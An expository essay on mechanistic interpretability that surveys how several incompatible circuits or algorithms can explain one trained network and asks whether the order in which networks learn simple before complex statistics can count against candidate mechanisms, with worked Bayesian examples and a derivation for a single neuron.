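# Using the order in which neural networks learn to judge which mechanism they contain

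## Why several mechanisms can fit one trained network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights from examples, and nobody writes down the method the finished network uses to turn an input into an output. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to recover this method by examining the network's insides. Researchers in this field repeatedly find that several incompatible accounts of one network can pass every test they apply. Separate research has found that networks tend to learn simple statistical patterns in their data before complicated ones. If that order is regular enough, it may be evidence about which account is right.

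Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. The training program draws a small random batch of examples, measures how wrong the network's outputs are, works out which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, and moves every weight a small step in that direction. It then repeats the process with another batch. Training a language model takes many thousands of these steps, and researchers often save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way.

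The simplest networks consist of neurons arranged in layers. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the result, its activation. Language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer, which reads text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token's position a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Every component reads from the stream and adds its output back to it, so that one layer's work amounts to

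$$x_{i+1} = x_i + \sum_h \Delta_h(x_i) + \Delta_{\text{mlp}}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

Here $x_i$ is the stream as it enters layer $i$, and $\Delta_h$ is what attention head $h$ adds. An attention head moves information between positions. At each token, it assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, then copies over a weighted mixture of their information. The last term comes from an MLP, a block of ordinary neurons that processes each position separately after the heads have written to the stream. Because the stream is a running sum, a component can use the output of any earlier component. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use as their standard test case, has only 12 layers of 12 heads, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 connections between its components.

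### What a mechanism is and how researchers test one

A mechanism is the computation by which a trained network produces some behaviour, described in terms of its parts and what each one does. Researchers disagree about how large the parts should be. Early work looked at single neurons, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recounts. Later work turned to features extracted from many neurons at once and to circuits, which are subsets of the network's components and the connections between them. In five recent language models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components recurred across examples of a task but looked much the same for other tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but didn't recur across its examples.

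The basic test is ablation, in which the researcher switches off part of the network, for instance by setting its output to zero, and checks whether the behaviour suffers. A more discriminating test is to run the network on two different inputs, copy a part's activation from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as the proposed mechanism predicts.

These tests can give conflicting results. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small language model two-option questions about capital cities and picked out 12 neurons that seemed to matter. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect, which suggested that the chosen neurons were a mechanism for recalling capitals. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions barely changed the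 answer. The 12 neurons had nearly the same activations on every question, so zeroing them removed a constant that the model depends on, with no sign that it removed information about any particular capital. Swapping activations also relies on hidden assumptions. *Position* (2026) lists several, including that the swap doesn't activate a parallel pathway that is normally inactive.

### The XOR network

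In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined whether the accepted tests single out one explanation, using a network small enough to check exhaustively. The network computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which takes two bits, A and B, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network can do this in more than one way. It could compute "A or B" and "A and B", then return 1 when the first is true and the second is false. It could also compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", then return 1 when either is true. Both methods give the same outputs on all four inputs and differ only in their intermediate values.

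Méloux and colleagues applied the field's two search strategies to a network that had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly.

One strategy finds a circuit and then interprets it. To test it, researchers listed every subnetwork that connects inputs to output, ran each with everything else deleted, and kept the 85 that still computed XOR without error. They then looked for the logic gates that each circuit's neurons could be computing. A gate is a valid reading of a neuron if translating the neuron's activation into a bit always gives the same result as translating its inputs into bits and applying the gate. One neuron can have several valid readings. Suppose its activation is 0 when both input bits are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes "or" if the threshold between "off" and "on" is set between 0 and 1, and "and" if it is set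 between 1 and 2. The activations alone don't determine which threshold is right. Because these choices multiply through the layers, the 85 circuits had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, 45,543 in total.

The other strategy proposes an algorithm and then looks for it in the network. XOR has 56 formulas that use "and", "or" and negation and are no deeper than the network. Méloux and colleagues took two of them and searched for placements, meaning groups of neurons that could represent an algorithm's intermediate values. To test a placement, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm to what it would be on another input, made the matching swap in the network, and checked whether the two outputs agreed. The share of agreements is the interchange accuracy. Excluding redundant variants, 159 placements scored a perfect 1, including some for each algorithm.

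Statisticians call a model non-identifiable when the data can't determine its parameters, and Méloux and colleagues apply the term to networks that several mechanisms fit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats non-identifiability as the common cause of several problems in the field. It also points out that high interchange accuracy doesn't rule out other mechanisms, because each hypothesis is scored separately and a high score for one doesn't lower the score of an incompatible rival.

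Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm placed in different neurons as a separate, incompatible explanation, so their raw totals overstate the number of rival algorithms. Someone who only cares which algorithm the network follows could merge many of these explanations. But two different algorithms also both passed perfectly, which is harder to explain away. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in their experiments either.

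As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations found by the circuit-first search rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements found by the algorithm-first search rose from 8 to 3,700. The counts fell as the network learned up to four logic gates at once, then levelled off. A larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. For some purposes, it is reasonable to accept an explanation that isn't unique, so long as it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it, but meeting that standard doesn't show which mechanism the network contains.

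### Language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but several groups have looked for alternative circuits for the same behavior, most often on a small task called indirect object identification. In this task, the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary".

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for a circuit that does this task with all other connections set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each was 100% accurate. They shared 96 connections, while two random selections of those sizes would share about 46. Twenty searches without the penalty, from different random starting points, also found different circuits, with an average accuracy of 99.95% and only 20 connections present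 in all of them.

I would be careful with the word "found"

 in results like these. A search of this kind adjusts thousands of on-off switches until the task works, so it may assemble a solution that the intact model never relies on. The smallest circuit that Chen and colleagues report has three connections and is 86.7% accurate by itself. Cutting any one of the three in the intact model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, and they conclude that no connection is indispensable. Cutting any two, however, brings accuracy down to about 31%. The intact model evidently leans on this little group, if not on any single member of it.

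The smallest set of heads sufficient to carry an answer can be unique within a given model. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that differ from one another only in their random seed. In each model, they tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads by swapping in activations from another prompt and checking whether the answer changed to match that prompt. GPT-2 small needed three heads. Each of the other five needed two, and in each of them exactly one pair out of all 144 heads was sufficient. The result depends on how often the answer must follow the swap (at a threshold of 95%, some of the five need three heads), and it shows which heads carry the answer but not how they compute it.

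Uniqueness is less common at the level of neurons. Yavuz also used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, he found 12 neurons whose replacement could make a model answer with the intermediate step ("Simba") instead of "Scar", and he tested all 4,096 subsets of them. Among the questions where replacing all 12 changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. This pilot used very few questions, and the non-overlapping subsets appeared mostly where the model was already unsure of its answer.

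A single circuit can also hide more than one mechanism. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. The standard search returned one circuit that did well on both tasks, although the circuit for addition alone failed on the box questions. They then varied single tasks by changing the syntax or the number of people mentioned. The circuits for two variants each worked on the other's examples in only 43 of 136 pairs.

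Researchers disagree about whether differently wired circuits do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models (a family with public training data) on a task that requires copying a word from earlier in the text. They varied only how common the words were. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found only in the circuits for one word group, such as rare words, improved performance on the other groups 81 to 97% as much as on their own. Circuits from repeated searches were also interchangeable, and their accuracy on each other's test data was 99 to 102% of their accuracy on their own. As a check, they applied the same procedure to small models trained to follow two distinct rules, and it detected a difference. They conclude that the searches sample from many equivalent descriptions of one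 computation.

Mahale disagrees, arguing that equivalent circuits should succeed on the same examples. He analysed GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task using 15,840 combinations of defensible settings, of which 7,561 yielded a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections. The most common description placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, but nearly all of that agreement would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

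That argument is weaker than it looks. A third of his circuits had only ten connections, and circuits of that size were right about 51% of the time on a two-way choice, barely better than chance. For his most accurate circuits, which were right about 95% of the time, a low kappa means only that the few errors fall on different examples. The same could be true of the errors made by the Pythia circuits. In the four larger models, those circuits were right 88 to 96% of the time. Circuits with unrelated errors at those rates would agree on roughly 79 to 92% of examples, and the measured agreement was 78 to 93%. The two studies' results on this measure may therefore be closer than their conclusions. The studies also concern different tasks, and Mahale's covers one model, with a registered replication on a Pythia model still to come. The case for equivalence seems stronger for copying, where several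 kinds of test support it, than for indirect object identification, where Rai and colleagues found variants whose circuits fail on each other.

If many circuits describe the same computation, there are far fewer candidate mechanisms than circuits. Choosing between the mechanisms then requires further evidence that distinguishes computations rather than circuits.

### Simple and complex statistics

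All of these tests examine the finished network. Its training history also provides evidence, and using it requires a way to rank by complexity what a network has learned.

For text, the usual scale is the series of n-gram predictors, which guess the next word from the previous n−1 words. Take the unfinished sentence "She drank hot". A unigram predictor uses only overall word frequency, so it guesses "the". A bigram predictor uses "hot" and might guess "water". A trigram predictor uses "drank hot" and might guess "tea". Each step up adds one word of context and needs far more data to estimate.

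For images and other numerical data, the corresponding scale is the order of a statistic. In a set of face photographs, the mean is the blurred average face, with one brightness value per pixel. The covariance shows which pairs of pixels tend to brighten and darken together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at once, and much of what makes a sharp edge or the outline of an eye appears only in these statistics. Averages of products of pixel values are called moments. A cumulant is the part of a moment that lower orders don't account for. In a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, every cumulant beyond the covariance is zero.

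XOR is an example of a dependence that low-order statistics do not reveal. Suppose we toss two fair coins, score each as +1 or −1, and let a third variable be their XOR, with +1 standing for 0 and −1 for 1. Each variable averages zero and so does the product of any two, just as for three unrelated coins. But the product of all three is always +1, which a learner that tracked only means and covariances could not detect.

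Networks tend to use low-order statistics before high-order ones, which researchers call the distributional simplicity bias. Suppose two candidate mechanisms pass every test on the finished network, but one depends on a part that would have been useless until late in training, and the behaviour already appears in checkpoints from well before then. Can knowledge of how networks learn make one candidate less probable than the other, or even rule it out?

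## How the order of learning could count against a mechanism

Anyone who infers a network's mechanism from its training history has to specify which order they mean, because training and computation involve several sequences that are easy to confuse. For example, an imaginary network sorts photographs into faces and landscapes, and two candidate mechanisms fit all its observed behavior. The brightness mechanism compares the middle of the picture with its edges, which it can do with only means and covariances. The eye mechanism detects the outlines of eyes, which depend on statistics of third order and above.

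### Three kinds of order

The learning order is the sequence in which statistics of the data begin to influence the network's predictions. Researchers can measure it without examining the network's internals. They make artificial images that share the means and covariances of the real photographs but have no higher-order structure, then show both kinds to each checkpoint. If the network responds to them alike at step 1,000 and differently at step 5,000, higher-order statistics began to influence it between those steps.

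The formation order is the sequence in which components start to perform their functions. It includes, for example, the training step at which certain neurons start to respond to eye outlines. Researchers have to examine the network's internals at many checkpoints to find this order.

The processing order is the sequence in which a network's components act when it runs. The architecture fixes this order, so layer 1 acts before layer 2 on every input throughout training.

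A network's layers can learn in a different order from the one in which they compute. Training adjusts all the layers at once, and in some small tasks the last layer learns first. So although an eye detector in layer 3 needs information about edges from layer 1, that doesn't show that layer 1 learned first.

The order in which a network learns is also an unreliable guide to the order in which its components form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. These networks first memorise the training examples. The parts of a general method then grow gradually while performance on new problems is still poor, so components can form well before anyone could detect them from the network's answers. Many attention heads that develop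 slowly can also together produce a sudden improvement in the answers, even if no single component changes suddenly.

### The exclusion argument

An exclusion argument concludes that a mechanism is absent because a component it needs could not have formed in the observed order. It has four premises:

1. The mechanism needs component c to produce the behaviour.
2. Component c cannot form before statistic s influences the network's predictions, or without it.
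3. The behaviour appeared before s did.
4. The mechanism that produced the behaviour then is the one that produces it at the end of training.

Let $t_B$, $t_s$ and $t_c$ be the training steps at which the behaviour, the statistic and the component first appear. The premises about timing give

$$t_B < t_s \le t_c$$

so the network produced the behaviour before it had the component. Some other mechanism must have been responsible, and if the mechanism never changed, it still is. In the imaginary network, c is the eye detector and s is the higher-order statistics. If the network already sorts 95% of photographs correctly at step 1,000, when higher-order statistics have no influence yet, the argument rules out the eye mechanism. The reasoning is valid, but every premise can fail.

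A mechanism doesn't strictly need a component if another one can do the same job. In GPT-2, for example, cutting any one of three important connections barely affected performance on the Mary-and-John task. The components that do a job can also change during training. *Position*, Stella Biderman and colleagues' case for studying how models develop, describes research that followed circuits through training and found that the overall mechanism was consistent while the neurons taking part fluctuated. It is therefore safer to let c stand for a job, such as detecting eye outlines, than for particular neurons. But it is harder to tell when a network first does a job, because researchers who find no eye detector in one layer have to search the rest of the network.

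Why should c have to wait for s? The usual reason is that gradient descent strengthens a part of the network only when doing so reduces the error, so a part that is useless for now shouldn't grow. This doesn't guarantee a sequence, however. Take the smallest possible chain, two weights $a$ and $b$ that multiply an input of 1 to give $ab$, when the right answer is 1. If the error is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$, gradient descent in very small steps changes the weights at the rates

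$$\frac{da}{dt} = b(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a(1-ab)$$

The argument is right that $a$ doesn't move while $b$ is exactly 0. But training normally starts from small random numbers, and if both are positive, both weights grow. These rates imply that $a^2 - b^2$ never changes, so weights that start at 0.1 and 0.01 both finish within 1% of 1. So neither weight has to be in place first, even though each is useless without the other. A real delay needs another cause, such as a pattern in the data that is too weak or too rare to have much effect early on.

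*Position* raises the possibility that networks are biased towards frequent patterns, and that simple patterns just happen to be frequent. The order of learning would then depend on the data. A data set in which some complex pattern was very common might reverse the usual order, so the claim that c cannot form before s would have to be weakened to say that it usually doesn't.

Components can also start out with a different function. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that some induction heads later turn into heads that help a model learn a task from a few examples. In the photograph network, covariances already show which neighbouring pixels brighten together. That might be enough to produce a rough edge detector, which could later develop into an eye detector. Whether c "formed" early or late would then depend on how much of the finished component a researcher requires before counting it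 as formed.

Measurement problems make it hard to date the behaviour and the statistic. An all-or-nothing score can make a behaviour seem to appear abruptly, even if the probability the network gives the right answer has been rising smoothly for a long time. Because this error makes the behaviour look later than it was, it may cause researchers to miss a valid exclusion, but it won't lead them to make a false one.

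Dating s or c too late is worse, because it can wrongly rule out a mechanism. A statistic may affect predictions on a few kinds of input without visibly changing the average error. To date the component directly, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads some piece of information from the network's activations. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe from one checkpoint works less well at another, because the network may represent the same information differently there. A probe trained on the finished network could therefore miss an eye detector at an earlier checkpoint, even if the detector had already existed for thousands of steps. Training a new probe at each checkpoint avoids this problem but may date the component too early, because a new probe may pick up information that the network doesn't yet use.

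Finally, the network may have replaced its early mechanism later in training, as networks that memorise first and generalise later do. One way to look for a replacement is to average the weights of two checkpoints in different proportions and see whether the error rises between them. According to Barez and colleagues, a rise suggests that the checkpoints use different mechanisms, but the absence of a rise doesn't guarantee that they use the same one.

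### From exclusion to probability

Since researchers will rarely be certain of all four premises, they need to know how far an observed order should shift their confidence. Bayes' rule gives the answer for two candidates:

$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid E)}{P(M_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid M_1)}{P(E \mid M_2)}$$

Here $M_1$ is the brightness mechanism, $M_2$ is the eye mechanism and $E$ is the order of learning that researchers observed. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable that order is under each mechanism. The numbers in the examples below are hypothetical.

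Suppose first that researchers have checkpoints of the network itself and consider the two mechanisms equally probable before they look. They find that means influenced the network before covariances did, and covariances before anything more complex. If this order has a probability of 0.9 under both mechanisms, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay even. Nearly all networks learn simple statistics first, so confirming that this one did gives researchers very little evidence about which mechanism it contains when both are compatible with that order.

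Now suppose they find, more specifically, that the network sorted photographs well before it had an eye detector. This finding has a probability of 0.9 under the brightness mechanism. Under the eye mechanism it should be impossible, but there is a 0.1 chance that a probe dated the eye detector too late. The odds become 9 to 1 in favour of the brightness mechanism, or a probability of 90%. The accuracy of the dating limits how far the odds can move. If probes misdated components 30% of the time, the odds would be only 3 to 1, however firmly theory ruled out the observed order.

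That calculation assumes that the mechanism never changed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a network which ends with the eye mechanism started with another one. In those cases, the observed order is just as probable as it is under the brightness mechanism. Its overall probability under the eye mechanism is then

$$0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.26$$

and the odds drop from 9 to 1 to about 3.5 to 1. A modest doubt about replacement therefore does more damage than the risk of a faulty probe.

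Researchers also can't multiply the ratio by 9 again for every checkpoint at which the same probe finds nothing. If the probe can't detect the early form of the eye detector, it will miss that form at all of those checkpoints. The odds also compare only the two mechanisms in the calculation, and a third that nobody has thought of could be more probable than either.

Often there are no checkpoints to examine. Barez and colleagues note that access to them remains difficult to obtain. Researchers then have to rely on how similar networks learned. Suppose that mechanism $M$ can arise only under order $O$. Every run that ends with $M$ must have followed $O$, so $M$ can't be more common than $O$:

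$$P(M) \le P(O)$$

If $M$ develops only in runs that follow $O$, and $O$ occurred in 5% of comparable runs, the probability of $M$ is at most 5%. It may be far lower, because a run can follow $O$ and still end with a different mechanism. If 2% of the runs that don't follow $O$ could also end with $M$, the limit rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02, or about 7%.

The choice of comparable runs can matter much more than that. Suppose researchers train 1,000 networks and 50 follow $O$. Only 200 of the 1,000 learn the behaviour, and 40 of those follow $O$. For a network that shows the behaviour, the right cap is 20% rather than 5%. Comparable runs should match whatever researchers know about the network, including its design, size, data and the tests it passed. *Position* points out that researchers may find a behaviour in one model but fail to find it in another trained on slightly different data, so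 a pool of loosely similar runs could give a misleading figure.

Strict matching leaves fewer runs to count. Finding 20 closely matched runs, none of which followed $O$, doesn't show that the probability of $O$ is zero. Even if $O$ occurred in 14% of such runs, a sample of 20 would miss it about one time in twenty. If the network's own checkpoints later become available and reliably show that it followed $O$, the cap no longer applies, however rare $O$ is in other runs.

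### The case for using training history

In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, Naomi Saphra argued for studying training. The title is her name for explaining a network from its final state while ignoring how it developed. Borrowing from evolutionary biology, she notes that a structure in a network may be a side effect of training, or a leftover that has lost its original function, like the human tailbone. It may also depend on something that came earlier, as a complex eye depends on light sensing, and exclusion arguments rely on this kind of dependency.

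Saphra gives an example from her own research in which checkpoints helped to separate two explanations. She and her co-authors trained text classifiers repeatedly with different random seeds, and the finished models fell into clusters that handled unfamiliar examples differently. Either each run had become trapped in its own region of the space of possible weights, or the models in one cluster were slower and would eventually join the better cluster. Checkpoints showed that the models most central to a cluster became more closely tied to it as training went on, which favours the first explanation, although some models moved to a better cluster. This was a real test because the result could have gone the other way, but it tested why the runs differed, not which mechanism each model contained.

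Another of her examples is closer to a choice between mechanisms. In some language models, words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure have similar internal representations. The model may be tracking grammar, or merely which words often occur together, such as "football" and "match". Saphra thinks the grammatical explanation is more credible for some models, because they encode local information early and learn longer dependencies more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases. A model that merely tracked which words occur together would probably learn local patterns first as well, so that observation has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Most of the support for the grammatical explanation therefore comes from the finding about longer dependencies.

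In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) propose using training history more ambitiously, to explain a finished network through the abrupt changes, or phase transitions, that occurred during training. They compare the series of transitions to a transcript. In one branch of logic, a program corresponds exactly to a record of the steps that built it, and they hope to treat a network's history in a similar way. If most important components do form abruptly, exclusion arguments become easier to make, because it is clear when each component formed.

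Their mathematics comes from singular learning theory. It describes an ideal statistical learner that considers all possible weights at once and can jump between very different settings as more data arrive. Gradient descent follows a single path through the weights, and Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that its transitions are linked to those of the ideal learner. In a later review of the proposal, Vanessa Kosoy listed the relation between the ideal learner and gradient descent as one of two key pieces missing from the theory.

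Hoogland and colleagues also list ways their programme could fail. Most structures might form gradually, with no clear date. Transitions might be so frequent that nobody could pick out the important ones, or each might involve most of the network. Understanding the separate structures might not explain the whole network. Gradual formation is the most damaging of these possibilities for exclusion arguments. The attention heads that develop slowly and together produce a sharp improvement are an example of it.

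Later research has partly supported the programme. Barez and colleagues report that a measure of a network's effective complexity changes at points that coincide with known events in its development. But researchers have matched the changes to the events only after training, and nobody has yet used the measure to predict a transition. That is a serious gap for anyone who wants early warning of new capabilities. It matters less for ruling out a mechanism, which can be done after training, provided researchers decide how to date components before they see which dates would suit their hypothesis.

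In *Position*, Biderman and colleagues want researchers to ask why a model developed a behaviour, as well as why it gave a particular output. An account of the training process would apply to any model it produces, not to one set of weights. They would judge progress by whether researchers can predict the results of training, intervene when it goes wrong and eventually design it to produce the properties they want. They add that these abilities wouldn't be enough by themselves, since someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs without knowing what causes it. They also argue that partial regularities can guide expectations, as statistical laws do in thermodynamics and genetics, in reply to critics who consider neural networks too complex or too random for theory.

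A reader could accept all of this and still doubt that history helps identify the mechanism in one finished network, because why a behaviour developed is a different question from how the network produces it now. One of the examples does concern identification. Some neurons respond to only one class of input, and they once looked like promising building blocks for explanations. In 2021 two researchers found that these neurons harmed performance, and in 2023 the same researchers and three colleagues showed that the neurons were left over from early training. The history explained why the neurons were there, but the researchers already had evidence that they were unhelpful.

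Another simple check, which needs no theory of learning, is to apply an interpretability tool to a network before training. *Position* cites studies in which two popular tools gave plausible interpretations of untrained networks with random weights. One extracts features from activations, and the other highlights the parts of an input that seem to matter. Anyone who applied these tools only to trained networks could mistake such results for something the network had learned.

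### Is the finished network enough?

The opposing view is that researchers need only the trained network to identify its mechanism. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program. A programmer can often work out what such a program does without notes from the people who wrote it, because the code is a finite description of its behaviour on an enormous range of inputs. A network's weights are also a finite, though very long, description of its behaviour.

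In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network that has learned to handle new data already contains an explanation of its behaviour in its internal steps. A faithful explanation has to match those steps layer by layer, as well as give the same outputs. Researchers can check this unusually well because they know every weight exactly, can repeat any experiment and can change any activation.

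This view is clearly right that training history can't make a claim about the present mechanism true or false. Two networks with the same design and identical weights compute the same thing in the same way, however different their histories. Training history can only be evidence about the mechanism, which the finished network's design and weights determine.

Researchers may still need that evidence. Even with complete access to the XOR network, they found that two different algorithms perfectly passed a test of their intermediate steps. A layer-by-layer comparison depends on how someone interprets the activations. Olah describes a similar difficulty for programmers, who must work out what each position in memory represents.

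Training history wouldn't necessarily resolve the XOR case either. The neuron in that case has activations of 0, 1 and 2, and could be computing "or" or "and" depending on where the threshold goes. At an earlier checkpoint, its activations might have been 0, 1 and 1, which fit only "or". But the later layers now receive 0, 1 and 2, and what they do with those values doesn't depend on what they received before. If both descriptions fit every fact about the current network equally well, its history can't make one of them correct.

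History is more useful when the candidate mechanisms differ in some way that researchers could test in the trained network but haven't. This must be common in language models, which have far more possible circuits than anyone could ever test. Researchers can use evidence about the order of learning to help choose which candidates to test. Saphra claims little more than this in The Gradient, where she concedes that causal claims require interventions and that researchers can make some simple claims without studying training. Advocates of the developmental approach also disagree about how much history is necessary. In the discussion under the proposal by Hoogland and colleagues, co-author Daniel Murfet guessed that the information needed to understand a structure is present at the transition itself, so researchers needn't retrace its formation step by step.

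Ruling out a mechanism because of its history implies a prediction about the finished network. If the photograph network doesn't use the eye mechanism, blurring the outlines of the eyes while preserving the brightness of each region should barely affect its accuracy. If accuracy falls sharply, at least one premise is probably false, and the first to doubt is that the mechanism never changed.

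## Theory of why simple statistics are learned first

An exclusion argument needs a reason why a component couldn't have formed before a certain statistic began to influence the network. Past training runs can provide that reason, but only for networks much like the ones trained. A derivation from gradient descent would be better because it would also show when the usual order doesn't hold.

In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) proposed the distributional simplicity bias (DSB). They conjectured that a parametric model trained on a classification task by stochastic gradient descent distinguishes its inputs using statistics of increasingly high order as training progresses. A parametric model is any model with a fixed set of adjustable numbers, so the conjecture covers more than neural networks. It concerns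 which features of the data influence a model, whereas most earlier work on simplicity described the function the model computes, which tends to start out nearly linear and become more complicated. These two kinds of complexity do not always increase together, and they do not in the one case that Refinetti and colleagues worked out mathematically.

### One neuron

In that case a single neuron sorts inputs into two equally common classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input $x$ is a list of numbers, centred so that the average over all inputs is zero. The neuron takes a weighted sum $\lambda = w \cdot x$ and applies an S-shaped function $\sigma$, and training reduces the average of $(\sigma(\lambda) - y)^2$. With very small steps, the weights change at the rate

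$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma(\lambda) - y)\,\sigma'(\lambda)\,x\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning and absorbs constant factors.

The next step is to write $\sigma$ as a power series in $\lambda$. Because $\lambda$ is proportional to the weights, this sorts the right-hand side by powers of the weights:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = a\,m - b\,K w + (\text{terms in } w^2, w^3, \dots)$$

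Here $a$ and $b$ are positive constants, $m$ is the mean of the +1 class minus the mean of the −1 class, and $K$ holds the average product of each pair of input numbers over both classes together.

While the weights are tiny, every term that contains them is negligible and only $a\,m$ remains. The weights therefore grow in the direction of $m$, and the neuron classifies an input by how far it lies along the line from one class average to the other. If this were the only term, the weights would grow forever without changing direction.

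As they grow, $Kw$ starts to matter, and the two terms balance when $bKw = am$. It isn't obvious how $K$ could help, since it ignores the labels. But it splits into two parts:

$$K = \tfrac{1}{2}C + \tfrac{1}{4}\,m m^\top$$

$C$ is the within-class covariance, which adds up how the inputs of each class vary around their own mean. Substituting this into the balance gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,b\,C w = \big(a - \tfrac{1}{4}\,b\,(m \cdot w)\big)\,m$$

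The bracketed term on the right is a number, so $Cw$ points along $m$ and $w$ points along $C^{-1}m$. This direction is Fisher's linear discriminant, which gives less weight to measurements that vary a lot within each class.

Suppose, for example, that $m = (2, 1)$ and $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The neuron starts out pointing along (2, 1). Dividing by the variances turns it to (2/4, 1/1), or (0.5, 1). The first measurement separates the class averages more widely but is noisier, so its weight falls from twice that of the second measurement to half. The input (−1, 1.5) has a weighted sum of −0.5 with the early weights and +1 with the later ones, so the neuron's predicted class changes. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, this change in direction raises accuracy from about 80% to 84%.

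Statistics beyond the covariance come in through higher powers of the weights. Refinetti and colleagues show that the quadratic terms add no statistical information. The cubic terms contain the fourth moment of the inputs, and what this adds to the means and covariances is the fourth cumulant within the classes. Writing it as $Q$, the new balance is

$$c_1 m = c_2\,C w + c_3\,Q(w, w, w)$$

where the $c$'s are constants and $Q(w,w,w)$ is the vector that results from multiplying three of the cumulant's four slots by the weights. For Gaussian classes $Q$ is zero and Fisher's discriminant is the end of the story. For classes that are slightly non-Gaussian, the weights shift from Fisher's direction $w_F$ by an amount proportional to $-C^{-1}Q(w_F, w_F, w_F)$.

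In the data set that Refinetti and colleagues used, the two classes fill separate rectangles, and this shift turns the neuron towards the line that separates them perfectly. When they replaced the within-class cumulant with the ordinary fourth moment, the correction pointed the wrong way.

They also trained the neuron on samples from this data set. Its weights first lined up with $m$, then moved towards Fisher's discriminant, and finally approached the perfect boundary. The derivation assumes that $\lambda$ is small, but the simulated neuron started with weights large enough to make $\lambda$ typically about 1. The algebra therefore identifies the directions the neuron passes, but the simulation is better evidence for their order. Refinetti and colleagues add that the analysis doesn't readily extend even to two-layer networks. For larger networks, their evidence comes from training on artificial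 copies of real images.

### Statistics without new components

The neuron remains a single linear threshold throughout training. It compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a fixed value, so its decision boundary is always a straight line. Means, covariances and fourth-order statistics influence it one after another, but no component forms. A network that learns statistics in a certain order therefore need not be forming components in that order.

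The finished neuron also doesn't calculate anything of fourth order when it runs. The fourth cumulant affected the final values of the weights, but the neuron still computes the same kind of sum as before. In the imaginary network that sorts faces from landscapes, researchers might find that higher-order statistics begin to influence the answers at step 5,000. They couldn't conclude that an eye detector formed at that point, because the old brightness comparison with slightly different weights might produce the same result.

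This doesn't refute the premise of an exclusion argument, that a component can't form before a statistic, but it does show that the converse is unsafe to assume. It also suggests a more modest exclusion, based on weights. A mechanism that requires this neuron to point along $C^{-1}m$ couldn't have been in place while the covariance had no influence, unless $m$ and $C^{-1}m$ pointed the same way.

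### A Taylor expansion of the loss

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, give an argument that isn't limited to one neuron. They hold the network fixed and ask how its average error, or loss, depends on the data. For an input that is a single number with mean $\mu$, the answer is

$$\mathbb{E}[L(x)] = L(\mu) + \frac{L''(\mu)}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^2] + \frac{L'''(\mu)}{6}\,\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^3] + \cdots$$

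Each term in the equation multiplies one moment of the data by one derivative of the loss. With many inputs, there are also terms for products of different inputs. The equation also applies to text, because n-gram frequencies are moments in a suitable encoding.

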